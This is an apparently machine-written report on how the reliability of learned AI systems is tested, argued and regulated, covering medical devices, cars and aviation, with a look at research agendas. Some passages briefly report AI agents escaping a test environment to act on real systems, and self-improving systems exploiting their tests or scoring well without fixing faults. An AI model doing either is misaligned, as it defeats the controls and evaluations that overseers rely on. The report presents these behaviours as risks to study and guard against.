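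A developer can stage a release by giving an update to a few users before everyone else. If a service has a million uses a day, releasing the update to 1 per cent of users gives about 10,000 uses in a day. A day without failures then puts the failure rate below about 3 in 10,000, provided that someone would notice the failures. A short trial can still miss failures that occur only in other conditions, so a day in July won't reveal that a heating controller can no longer handle frost.

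Rolling back to an earlier version limits how long a bad update can do harm, but it doesn't undo harm already done. It can also be difficult. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, developers may have to restore matching versions of the model, memory, tools and controller together. Otherwise, an agent might combine its old model with notes from the new one, and nobody has tested that combination. *Early and accelerated access programs for medical devices in the European Union* recommends setting rules in advance for stopping or rolling back an update, which leaves less room to explain away bad results.

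Engineers use reliability growth models to estimate how a product's failure rate falls as they find and repair faults. Pan and colleagues propose treating each self-update as a repair, then recording the version, testing it independently and comparing failures before and after. This uses the system's whole history instead of starting again after each update. But a growth model is useful for prediction only if the trend continues, and a learning system can undo old repairs when it forgets. Detecting an improvement also requires many failures. If a system fails 20 times before an update and 10 times in the same amount of use afterwards, a fall at least that large would happen about 5 per cent of the time even if the update had done nothing.

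All these methods need a distinct version of the system and some time to examine it. They work reasonably well for a bank that retrains its fraud program every three months. An agent that changes its notes after every task would have to hold its changes and apply them in batches, which would lose some of the benefit of learning immediately.

### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally judges a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A maker generally has to apply again before making a significant change. *AEGIS*, a paper on governing medical AI, notes that partly for this reason, makers of machine-learning devices generally lock them before sale, so that they stop learning. By June 2026, the FDA had cleared or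 authorised more than 1,500 such devices.

A predetermined change control plan lets a maker get approval for certain changes in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks the maker to state three things:

- which changes it plans to make;
- how it will develop, test and introduce them;
- how they could affect the device's safety and effectiveness.

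The FDA reviews the plan together with the original device. The maker can then introduce the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, has gone through this process. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the software's maker retrained the model under a plan that the FDA had approved with the original version. The update had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity (the shares of ill and healthy people it classifies correctly). The maker tested it on a locked set of cases that included no patients from the training data. The maker also had to show that the new version was not unacceptably worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

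Fibresolve's maker still had to collect new evidence for the new version, so the plan is consistent with the argument that evidence lapses. The FDA's approval of the procedure does carry over. This division of work is sensible, but it depends on the maker running the tests properly and on the original targets still being the right ones.

Few makers use these plans. Of 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, only 43 (5.4 per cent) had one, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), a news report on research by Dabek and colleagues. Makers publicly reported all the elements the researchers looked for, including how they would tell users about a change, for only 72 per cent of those 43 devices.

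*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found a higher share, with plans for 28 of 168 devices from 2024, or 16.7 per cent. The two studies apparently counted different sets of devices, because the other study's 794 devices over three years average about 265 a year. In both studies, the great majority of devices had no plan.

Dabek and colleagues couldn't identify what was holding makers back. One likely reason is that a plan covers only changes the maker can foresee, and *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, a paper on EU rules, says that foreseeing them is often impossible for innovative AI devices. Although a maker can promise to retrain a lung model on more scans, it can't list in advance what an agent will write in its own instructions. An approved plan also doesn't give blanket permission for autonomous learning,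 so it wouldn't cover a device that updates itself freely after every patient.

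## How regulators decide that a system may be used

A change control plan sets out how a maker may alter a medical device, but the regulator first has to decide whether to allow the device at all. Regulators have to weigh several kinds of incomplete evidence, because testing can't confirm the lowest failure rates and mathematical proofs cover only small networks. One way to organise this evidence is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

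### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

A safety case begins with a claim about the whole system. Its writer divides this claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with evidence, such as a test result, and states the assumptions the argument depends on. The National Academies cite UL 4600, a standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, as a good example of the method because it requires both evidence and reasoning for every safety claim.

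The short case below is invented and concerns a car that uses a learned detector and, separately, radar to detect pedestrians. Its main claim is that, on dry city streets in daylight, the car misses fewer than one in a million pedestrians in its path.

| Step | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The car drives itself only on dry city streets in daylight | Its light and rain sensors stopped it in all 300 trials outside these conditions | The trials covered the ways in which conditions can change |
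| 2. The detector misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 10,000 | It missed none in 30,000 encounters chosen at random from test drives | People and streets in use resemble those in the test drives |
| 3. The radar misses fewer than 1 in 100 | It missed 3 of 1,000 dummies on a test track | Real people are no harder for the radar to detect than dummies |
| 4. Both miss fewer than 1 in a million | 1/10,000 × 1/100 | The detector and the radar fail independently |

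Step 4 is the weakest because it has no evidence of its own. The radar matters only when the detector misses someone, and the test drives contained no such case. A child who runs out between two parked vans may be hidden from both the detector and the radar. If the radar missed half of the pedestrians that the detector misses, the car could overlook one in 20,000. Over ten million encounters, it would overlook 500 people instead of ten.

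The maker could fix this step by staging encounters that are hard for the detector, such as people crouching or half hidden, until the detector had missed 300 of them. If the radar detected all 300, the rule of three would support the figure of 1 in 100, at least for misses of the staged kind. Step 2 would then probably be the weakest, since nobody can show that the test drives included everything important that occurs on the streets. The National Academies conclude that learned perception will never be perfect and that engineers have to design the rest of the system to allow for its errors.

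### Arguing towards a fixed conclusion

The maker usually writes the safety case, and starts from the conclusion that the product is safe. People who have to defend a conclusion tend to look for evidence that supports it. In the example, the maker has good reason to test the radar on dummies in plain view and little reason to look for cases like the child between the vans. A long, well-organised document can also give readers the impression that someone has checked everything.

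In 2006 a Nimrod, a conventional British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had recently been completed, but an official review in 2009 found that it had missed the danger, largely because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with such a long service record was safe anyway.

Defenders of safety cases can reply that every method of approval depends heavily on the maker's evidence, and that a written argument at least shows where the evidence is thin. An outsider can find the fault in step 4 because the maker had to write down the assumption of independence. A fixed checklist gives the maker less freedom to choose which questions to answer, but a checklist for ordinary cars would not cover training data.

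They can also point to ways to counter the bias. A company can have the writer list the reasons why each step might be false, and an assessor from outside the design team can try to break the argument. UL 4600 calls for independent assessment and for measurements after release that would show whether a claim has stopped being true. In the example, the maker could count how often the radar reports a pedestrian whom the detector has missed. More than a few such reports would contradict step 2.

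These replies are good, but they depend on an assessor who examines the safety case carefully and can refuse to approve it. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, which the review criticised for supporting the case without checking it properly. An assessor whom the maker pays and can replace is also in a weaker position than a regulator who can keep the product off the market.

### Road vehicles

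US carmakers certify their own vehicles, so they need no federal approval before they sell a new model. The federal road safety regulator can investigate afterwards and require a recall. According to the National Academies, it usually becomes involved near the end of development, whereas the federal aviation regulator takes part early. States such as California also require permits for self-driving cars. In the EU, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale.

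Makers of self-driving cars can follow three voluntary documents, which address different problems:

| Document | Problem it addresses | Version |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Whether the safety case for the whole vehicle is complete and well supported | Third edition, 2023 |
| ISO 21448 | Harm from a car in which nothing has broken | First edition, 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | How to specify, train, test and monitor the learned parts | First edition, 2024 |

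UL 4600 lists topics that the safety case must address and leaves the maker to argue that the system is safe enough. It sets no maximum failure rate and prescribes no particular road test, so two makers could both follow it and accept quite different risks.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that can arise even when every part of a car works as designed, such as when low sun blinds a camera or a detector has never learned to recognise someone on a mobility scooter. Older car standards concentrate on faults, such as a broken sensor or a software bug, and largely leave these hazards out. ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether they are dangerous and whether the engineers know about them. The engineers search for unknown dangerous situations, then change the design or narrow the operating domain until the risk from the known ones is acceptable. They still can't tell how many dangerous situations they have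 missed, which also limits accelerated testing.

ISO/PAS 8800 applies this thinking to learned components. It calls for separate requirements and checks for the training data, and for an argument that the finished component meets its safety requirements. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a type of document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard and must review within a few years.

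None of the three bans a learned component from making driving decisions alone, and self-driving cars already carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. A maker may add a conventional safeguard, such as a radar-based emergency brake, to back up the learned parts, but it must justify this choice in the safety case.

The National Academies want to shift from investigating safety after accidents to having makers show beforehand that a system is safe enough for broad use. They also recommend review boards similar to those that protect people in medical research. A company would submit its plan to the board before a trial, and the board would review it again as the trial changed. Test drives can't show before release that a system has a low death rate, so a workable version of the proposal would probably let a company expand in stages, using the evidence from each stage to justify the next.

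### Aviation

Aviation regulators give learned systems much less freedom. In Europe the regulator is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. EASA (2026) sorts AI systems into four levels:

| Level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information, with no link to a decision |
| 1 | Helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight |
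| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time |

EASA wants more evidence when the risk is higher or people rely more on the system. An applicant should be able to state the system's purpose, the limits of its operating domain, where the data came from, and how the system performs in normal, abnormal and extreme conditions. The applicant also has to plan how to detect any decline in performance once the system is in service. EASA says that putting a person "in the loop" isn't enough unless that person's role is realistic. It also suggests that a software tool may not need its own approval if someone independently verifies all of its output.

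Most of this is still guidance or in draft. EASA published its current guidance for Levels 1 and 2 in March 2024. In June 2026 it proposed a new version that adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning, and took comments until 12 August. EASA proposed the first regulations in November 2025, for systems that assist or cooperate with people. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that comments on these had closed in March and that the agency still had to respond. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

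Two standards bodies, SAE International in the US and EUROCAE in Europe, have worked since 2019 on a joint standard for aircraft and air traffic equipment that contain learned components. Their presentation on the draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), explains why existing standards don't fit. Engineers can normally trace each piece of avionics code back to something the aircraft needs to do, and another person can read the code and check it. They can't trace or check parameters chosen by a training algorithm in this way. The draft therefore concentrates on the data, the training process and the measured performance of the finished model.

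The standard's first edition covers only supervised learning that ends before the system enters service, so it excludes systems that go on learning in use. Development assurance levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those whose failure has no effect on safety. The first edition goes no higher than level C, which corresponds to failures that the FAA grades as "major", so a maker can't use it for a learned component whose failure could bring down an aircraft.

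The committee says the limit guards against the uncertainties of a new technology. The limit also falls roughly where testing stops being practical, although the committee doesn't give that as its reason. A fleet of 100 aircraft could log enough failure-free hours in a year to confirm the FAA's limit for a major failure, but no practical test can confirm the FAA's limit for a catastrophic one.

The standard is late. After the first vote on it drew about 1,800 comments, the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A second edition is supposed to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning.

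A camera system from the Swiss company Daedalean that spots other aircraft and alerts the pilot appears to be the product that has gone furthest through approval. AIN's *Situational Intelligence* (2025) reports that Daedalean is seeking level C approval from the FAA and EASA for aeroplane and helicopter versions. In October 2025 the US pilots' association AOPA wrote that regulators had not yet certified any safety-critical AI for civil aviation. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025) reports that the American and European approaches still differ, so a maker may have to satisfy two sets of expectations.

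Approval of a product that contains machine learning may not cover the learned part. The FAA has authorised Aperture, a system that processes video from an aircraft's cameras, according to AVweb's *Universal Avionics Receives TSO Approval For Aperture*. Its maker, Universal Avionics, advertises machine learning for tasks such as spotting obstacles, but it is unclear from the announcement whether the authorisation covers those functions.

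Learned systems may operate more independently on the ground than in the air. SeeTrue (2026), which sells software that looks for prohibited items in cabin bags, announced a European certification that allows airports to use it in "image on alarm only" mode. Security staff look at a scan only if the software raises an alarm, so the software in effect clears all the other bags alone. In the air, the draft standard and the Daedalean project both suggest that a learned component would advise a pilot or do a job whose failure the crew can handle.

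### Medicine

The FDA clears most AI devices through a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. This means that the new device has the same purpose and is about as safe and effective. For a program that reads scans, the maker can often show this by running it on stored images and comparing its answers with those of experts. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk goes through a review called De Novo. The riskiest devices need full premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trials.

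Testing for equivalence makes sense when a new device differs little from an old one, but small differences can add up. Suppose regulators allow each new program to find one percentage point fewer tumours than the program it is compared with. After five generations, a maker could sell a program that finds five points fewer than the original. Tests on stored images also leave out the doctor, whose response to the program determines what happens to the patient.

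A randomised trial can measure how well a doctor and a program perform together, but very few of the roughly 1,500 AI devices that the FDA has allowed are supported by one. AI for colonoscopy is an exception, with 20 trials. In breast screening, only one randomised trial of AI support, the Swedish MASAI trial, had reported results by early 2026, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

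Swedish clinics normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. From April 2021 to December 2022, a trial there randomly assigned 105,934 women either to that procedure or to one supported by AI. In the AI group, a commercial program scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do in the AI group than in the standard group.

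The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers not found at screening but diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The cancer counts in the table's first two rows are calculated from the published rates.

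| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found by screening | about 338 | about 262 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that AI support would lead to less than 20 per cent more interval cancers than double reading. The measured rate with AI support was 12 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The upper end is below 20 per cent, so the AI procedure passed. But the interval includes no difference, so AusDoc's headline, which credits AI with a 12 per cent cut, overstates the result. AuntMinnie's headline, that AI finds more interval cancers, reverses the measured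 result.

Higher sensitivity is the stronger result, since chance is an unlikely explanation for it (*p* = 0.031), but it also needs careful interpretation. Screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, yet only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the other 65 or so were presumably slow-growing cancers that the next screening round would have caught, and finding those earlier may help. Others may never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. The AI group had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48), which is encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues present this comparison as descriptive only. Comparing deaths between the groups would take many more years.

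MASAI is still far better evidence than a score on stored images, because it measured what happened to women when radiologists worked with the program. Its results apply to one program in one country's screening service. That program was at least three years old when the final results appeared, so a clinic that buys a newer version has to rely partly on the argument that the update did not make it worse.

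A radiologist read every examination in the trial, so the AI never cleared a woman on its own, but it did determine which examinations a second radiologist would also read. The National Academies note that AI for imaging and diagnosis commonly works this way, advising a practitioner who remains responsible for the patient. Other safety-critical fields, they add, generally expect a maker to show that a system is safe without counting on human intervention. One exception in medicine is IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018. The program examines photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes and recommends whether to refer the patient, without a specialist reading the images.

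### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies across industries and classifies certain uses as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and safety functions in many regulated products. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently for as long as they are in use. Makers must state a system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions. Systems must also withstand errors and faults as far as possible, for example through backups and fail-safe plans. Makers must guard against attacks such as planting false training data.

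The article sets no maximum failure rate. A hospital could learn from the instructions that a program is 94 per cent accurate, but it would still need to find out how often, and how badly, the program would fail on the hospital's own patients. Technical standards are supposed to define "appropriate" in terms that a maker can test for each kind of product.

One clause of the Act requires makers of systems that keep learning after release to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs. The sepsis program that learned from the effects of its own alarms had this kind of feedback loop. The clause doesn't forbid learning in use or specify how much new evidence each version needs. The Act also allows makers to describe future changes in the first assessment, so that they don't need a new one for each change. Like the FDA's change control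 plans, this covers only changes that the maker can foresee.

Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars or aircraft, but EU bodies have to take its requirements into account when they write the rules for those industries. EASA presents its proposed regulations as a response to the part of the Act that contains Article 15.

These duties have not yet taken effect. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products, but the standards were not ready. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Until then, makers have to follow the existing law for their product but not Article 15.

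## Whether more capable models suffice, and the research proposed

By the time Article 15 takes effect, AI models will probably be much more capable than they are now. If reliability comes with capability, much of the work on monitors, proofs and safety cases may turn out to be unnecessary. The argument for this view has three premises:

1. AI systems fail mainly because they lack skill.
2. Their skill keeps rising.
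3. Further training removes rare failures as well as common ones.
4. So future systems will be reliable without separate work on reliability.

### Whether failures come from a lack of skill

The best evidence for the first premise comes from the agent tests. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 was almost four times as accurate as Claude 3 Haiku, and there were far more tasks that it solved on every attempt. Rabanser and colleagues also found that larger models are generally better calibrated, more robust and safer, and that models that reason before answering are generally more reliable than those that don't.

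However, some of these gains may not come from capability. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers deliberately trained recent models for calibration and safety, but can't confirm this because the companies keep their training methods secret. If the researchers are right, separate work on reliability improves it, which counts against the conclusion that more capable models suffice.

Some failures have little to do with skill, because a chatbot can't know about a symptom the user doesn't mention or a refund rule the airline changed last night. Other failures require skill. In 2026, agents left a test environment and acted on real systems, where a weaker agent might never have found a way out. Pan and colleagues count this as a reliability failure because the agents were operating outside the conditions set for them.

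### Whether reliability is just high accuracy

A related objection is that there is no point in measuring reliability separately, because a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this is true of a perfect model, since an agent that always succeeds is consistent and can be calibrated by always reporting full confidence. But they reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder tests as models improve. Two imperfect agents can be equally accurate while one always fails on the same tasks and the other fails unpredictably.

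This reply is right about current agents, but accuracy limits the range of possible consistency even when accuracy is well below 100 per cent. If an agent's average success rate is *a*, its outcome consistency is at least (2*a* − 1)², and its pass^5 is between *a*⁵ and *a*. Both minimums occur when the agent has the same chance of success on every task.

| Accuracy | Lowest possible outcome consistency | Possible range of pass^5 |
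|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.36 | 33 to 80% |
| 95% | 0.81 | 77 to 95% |
| 99% | 0.96 | 95 to 99% |
| 99.9% | 0.996 | 99.5 to 99.9% |

An agent with 99 per cent accuracy therefore can't be very inconsistent over five runs. But the table covers only repeated runs of the tested tasks. The same agent might do much worse when users reword their requests, and its few failures might all be severe, such as deleting a database. High-stakes uses also involve far more than five runs. With 99 per cent accuracy, the chance of 1,000 successes in a row could be as low as 0.004 per cent.

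### Whether rising skill means fewer failures

The second premise is the best supported, since METR's time horizons and most other measures of capability have risen quickly. But people give more capable models harder jobs and check their work less. Suppose an assistant gets 10 per cent of its jobs wrong and a reviewer catches 80 per cent of the errors, so 2 per cent of jobs reach customers with a mistake. Its successor gets only 4 per cent wrong, but the company stops reviewing its work, and the share of jobs that reach customers with a mistake doubles to 4 per cent.

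### The cost of each further nine

Engineers often count reliability in nines. A system that works 99 per cent of the time has two nines, one that works 99.9 per cent has three, and each further nine cuts the failure rate to a tenth. Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that each further nine takes about the same amount of work.

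If this rule of thumb were true, enough effort would achieve very high reliability, but a developer whose system works 90 per cent of the time would have done only a sixth of the work needed to reach 99.9999 per cent.

The gap is even larger for high-stakes uses. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies committee, contrasts the 95 or 97 per cent accuracy that may satisfy machine-learning researchers with an error rate of 10⁻⁹. The difference is seven or eight nines if both figures count errors over the same units.

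SafeTRANS's *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications* (2023), a research plan from a German network for transport safety, cites a less encouraging estimate from a 2021 article. According to the article, the computing needed for training should in theory grow with at least the fourth power of the improvement in performance, but in practice it had grown with at least the ninth. At the ninth power, halving the error rate would take 512 times as much computing (2⁹), and cutting it to a tenth, for example from 99% to 99.9% reliability, would take a billion times as much (10⁹).

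The two claims are compatible if available computing power grows by a constant factor each year. If it quadrupled every year, for example, each further nine of reliability would take about 15 years at the ninth power and 7 years at the fourth. The estimate is five years old and is a poor guide to today's models, which also improve through better data and training methods.

Both claims are about overall error rates. Rare failures may be harder to remove because training requires examples of them. SafeTRANS points out that examples of a child running into the road can be very expensive, unethical or even impossible to collect. If a situation occurs once in ten million miles, a fleet has to drive ten billion miles to record it 1,000 times. Developers can simulate such situations only if they think of them.

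Defenders of the third premise can plausibly reply that a model with broad enough training may cope with a situation it has never seen. But the National Academies list as an open question how much the risk from unfamiliar objects falls when a model is trained on huge collections of unrelated images. Rabanser and colleagues also leave open whether models become reliable as they grow. Their results suggest that growth alone isn't enough, but settling the question would require experiments that vary model size, training data and agent design separately.

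The argument is therefore fairly convincing for everyday tasks that occur often in training and have a clear right answer. It is much weaker for high-stakes uses, where most of the risk may come from events that hardly appear in the data.

### Being reliable and being shown to be reliable

Even if the argument were correct, users would still need evidence that a particular model is reliable. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 3,000 cases. If the model fails once in a million cases, the hospital has a 99.7 per cent chance of seeing no failures. If it fails once in 10,000 cases, that chance is still 74 per cent, so a test without failures could hardly show the hospital which of the two it had.

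Rapid progress makes this problem worse, because each new model needs new evidence. A higher test score isn't enough, because a system that improves itself may have learned to exploit the test, as Pan and colleagues warn. More capable models can help produce evidence, for example by writing tests or proofs, but someone still has to check that the tests match real use and that the proofs cover the right property.

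### The National Academies' ten research gaps

The National Academies conclude that using learned components safely in physical systems requires a new engineering discipline that combines machine learning with systems engineering. They list ten research gaps, which fall into four groups. They don't define when a gap is closed, so the criteria in the last column are suggestions.

| Group | What is missing | A result that would close the gaps |
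|---|---|---|
| Data and benchmarks | 1. Tools for specifying and collecting the data a component needs<br>2. Public data sets for safety-critical tasks | A data set on which a good score predicts a low rate of harm in use |
| Learning under change | 3. Learning methods and theory for changing conditions<br>4. Practical ways to prevent or detect shortcuts<br>5. Ways to explain outputs that work at scale | A network that stays below a failure rate stated in advance when it moves to a new city or hospital |
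| Uncertainty | 6. A general way to express uncertainty about complex predictions<br>7. A general way to calibrate it | Forecasts that are right as often as they claim, even after conditions change |
| Verification and evaluation | 8. Proofs for larger networks, and new approaches to verification<br>9. Tests of whole systems throughout their working lives<br>10. Measures and safeguards for particular tasks | Tests before release that correctly predict how often the whole system fails in use |

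Developers often train systems on data that a business collected for other reasons. Thomas Dietterich, another member of the committee, told Frueh that developers should instead collect data to cover the conditions in which a system will operate, such as different weather and lighting.

The National Academies want each public data set to divide a task into scenarios and specify how much harm a failure in each could do. Developers would then have to keep the risk below a limit for every mix of scenarios in a given range. Suppose network A misses 1 pedestrian in 100,000 by day and 100 in 100,000 at night, while network B misses 20 in 100,000 at any time. A's overall rate is about 6 in 100,000 if 5 per cent of encounters happen at night, but about 50 if half of them do. If the limit is 25 in 100,000 for every mix in that range, only B passes, even though an ordinary test with few night scenes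 would favour A.

Such data sets would also have to cover components that model what a user knows or intends. This information is especially hard to collect. In one method, a hidden person plays the part of the system while participants think aloud.

Researchers have made some progress on failure data. Pan and colleagues use a public collection called DR-AIR, which includes the Californian disengagement records, a laboratory test of an image classifier under attack, and a simulation of how errors spread through a car's perception system. The collection contains no records from AI agents.

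**Learning under change.** A network that performs acceptably in every possible condition may be too cautious to perform well in most of them. The National Academies therefore suggest combining robustness with adaptation during use, for example by switching between several models. If the developer has tested all the models beforehand, no untested version would ever be in control, which would avoid much of the trouble with systems that keep learning.

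The ideal safeguard against shortcuts would be a guarantee that everything a network has learned reflects a real cause. Methods for learning causes exist, but they often require controlled experiments, which may be hard to arrange in safety-critical work. Tools that trace an answer to particular training examples can reveal shortcuts, but they are still too laborious for large-scale use.

Recent theory has not closed this group of gaps. Even the 2025 bound in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* requires some correct answers from the new setting.

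**Uncertainty.** A classifier can attach a probability to each label, but many systems make more complex predictions, such as the shape of a tumour or the paths of people and vehicles around a car. Engineers often describe the uncertainty in these predictions with a multidimensional bell curve, which can be badly wrong. Suppose a pedestrian at the kerb is equally likely to still be there in three seconds or to be four metres into the road. A bell curve fitted to these two outcomes puts the most likely position two metres into the road, where the pedestrian will almost certainly not be.

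SafeTRANS suggests the more modest aim of being wrong only in the safe direction. A system may overestimate the probability that someone is in the road, but it must never underestimate it. This could be easier to achieve than perfect calibration, but it would cause more unnecessary braking. SafeTRANS also describes calibrating a network for familiar and unfamiliar inputs at the same time as an unsolved problem. Conformal methods now extend to language models, but the 75 per cent accuracy that Xu and colleagues achieved in 2026 is far below what high-stakes use requires.

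**Verification and evaluation.** In 2025, the National Academies found that researchers had barely begun to test whole systems in use, and judged that language models were not yet ready for safety-critical applications. Since then, evaluation has changed more than verification, which has advanced mostly on networks far smaller than those in current products.

Researchers have since tested complete agents with repeated runs, broken tools and live services. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a draft method for planning such evaluations, from setting the purpose of the test to questioning the evidence. According to Pan and colleagues, other recent studies examine whether agents respect the user's permissions when delegating work and recover when one failure triggers others. But most of these studies are preprints that use simulated tasks or faults the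 researchers invented, so they can't yet be used to estimate how often agents fail in use.

### How the research agendas differ

The SafeTRANS network first submitted its roadmap to the German research ministry in December 2021, before it was published. Companies such as Bosch, Siemens and Volkswagen helped set its priorities. The roadmap groups its research challenges under eight headings, from defining the operating domain to constructing safety cases.

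SafeTRANS emphasises narrowing the operating domain more than the other agendas do. Its example is Line 1 of the Paris Metro, which runs without drivers. The design of the track and stations keeps people and other trains out of the way, so the control system never has to recognise a pedestrian. This makes safety much easier to demonstrate, but the construction is expensive and few streets could be closed off in the same way. SafeTRANS says engineers often don't know how to validate a system for a wide domain.

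It also raises a problem that the other agendas largely leave out. When several systems learn side by side while in use, each changes the conditions the others learn from, so their behaviour may swing back and forth instead of settling down.

The roadmap is less helpful for deciding what to fund first. In its worked example for one company, 43 of the 47 research challenges receive the same score for their importance to system safety.

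Pan and colleagues argue that researchers now need better records more than another classification of failures. A register of incidents can help engineers find similar cases, but they can't calculate a failure rate from it unless it also records how much each system was used. Pan and colleagues call for a shared set of field data that links every failure to the hours or tool calls in which it could have occurred, and to the versions of the model, tools, memory and rules in use at the time. The main obstacle is that companies usually keep such data private.

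Rabanser and colleagues make four recommendations:

- Test agents repeatedly, under changing conditions and at regular intervals, with newly generated tasks so that agents can't look up the answers.
- Design and train agents for reliability as well as capability.
- Require minimum scores before an agent moves from a trial to real work.
- Demand more reliability from agents that act without human approval.

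They warn that developers could train agents to score well without fixing the underlying faults. A company that adopts minimum scores would therefore need tests that the developer has not seen.

All four agendas recommend explicit operating conditions, tests that measure more than average accuracy, and continued checks after release. They differ in their main target for improvement.

| | The model | The system around it | The evidence |
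|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies | Learning methods that cope with change and avoid shortcuts | Safeguards for particular tasks | Better data sets, proofs and tests of whole systems |
| SafeTRANS | Networks that are easier to verify and obey known physical laws | Narrow operating domains, fallbacks and safe handovers to people | Safety cases that engineers keep up to date |
| Pan and colleagues | Retraining as a form of repair | Permissions and controls the agent can't bypass | Field data that include exposure |
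| Rabanser and colleagues | Training for consistency and discrimination | Limits on autonomy | Repeated and varied tests |

They also disagree about what to do first. SafeTRANS wants explicit specifications to play a larger part in machine learning, because engineers can't verify a system without them. Rabanser and colleagues prefer to start measuring agents now, while researchers are still working out what should count as a failure and what conditions an agent will meet, noting that software engineers counted defects before they had mature theories of reliability. Specifying first makes sense for a train or a braking system, but a complete specification might never be finished for an agent that handles open-ended requests, so measurement has to begin without one.

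Pappas told Frueh that safeguards against the mistakes of learned components are the most immediate challenge, while Pan and colleagues consider the lack of field data the main constraint on reliability research. These views are compatible, because safeguards can prevent harm now and field data would show how well those safeguards work. But a safeguard needs a safe fallback, which medical advice often lacks. In those cases, developers have to improve the model itself and then test it with the people who will rely on it.

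### Who pays for the work

Governments pay for some of this research. The US defence research agency DARPA supported work on verification through its Assured Autonomy programme, and in the UK, ARIA funds mathematical tools for guaranteed safety. SafeTRANS planned a joint German research centre where companies and universities would work on the same applications.

Private funders and AI companies also support this research. Rabanser and colleagues received support from several Princeton programmes, Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving, and computing credits from OpenAI and Google. They tested both companies' models and concluded that their reliability had improved only slightly.
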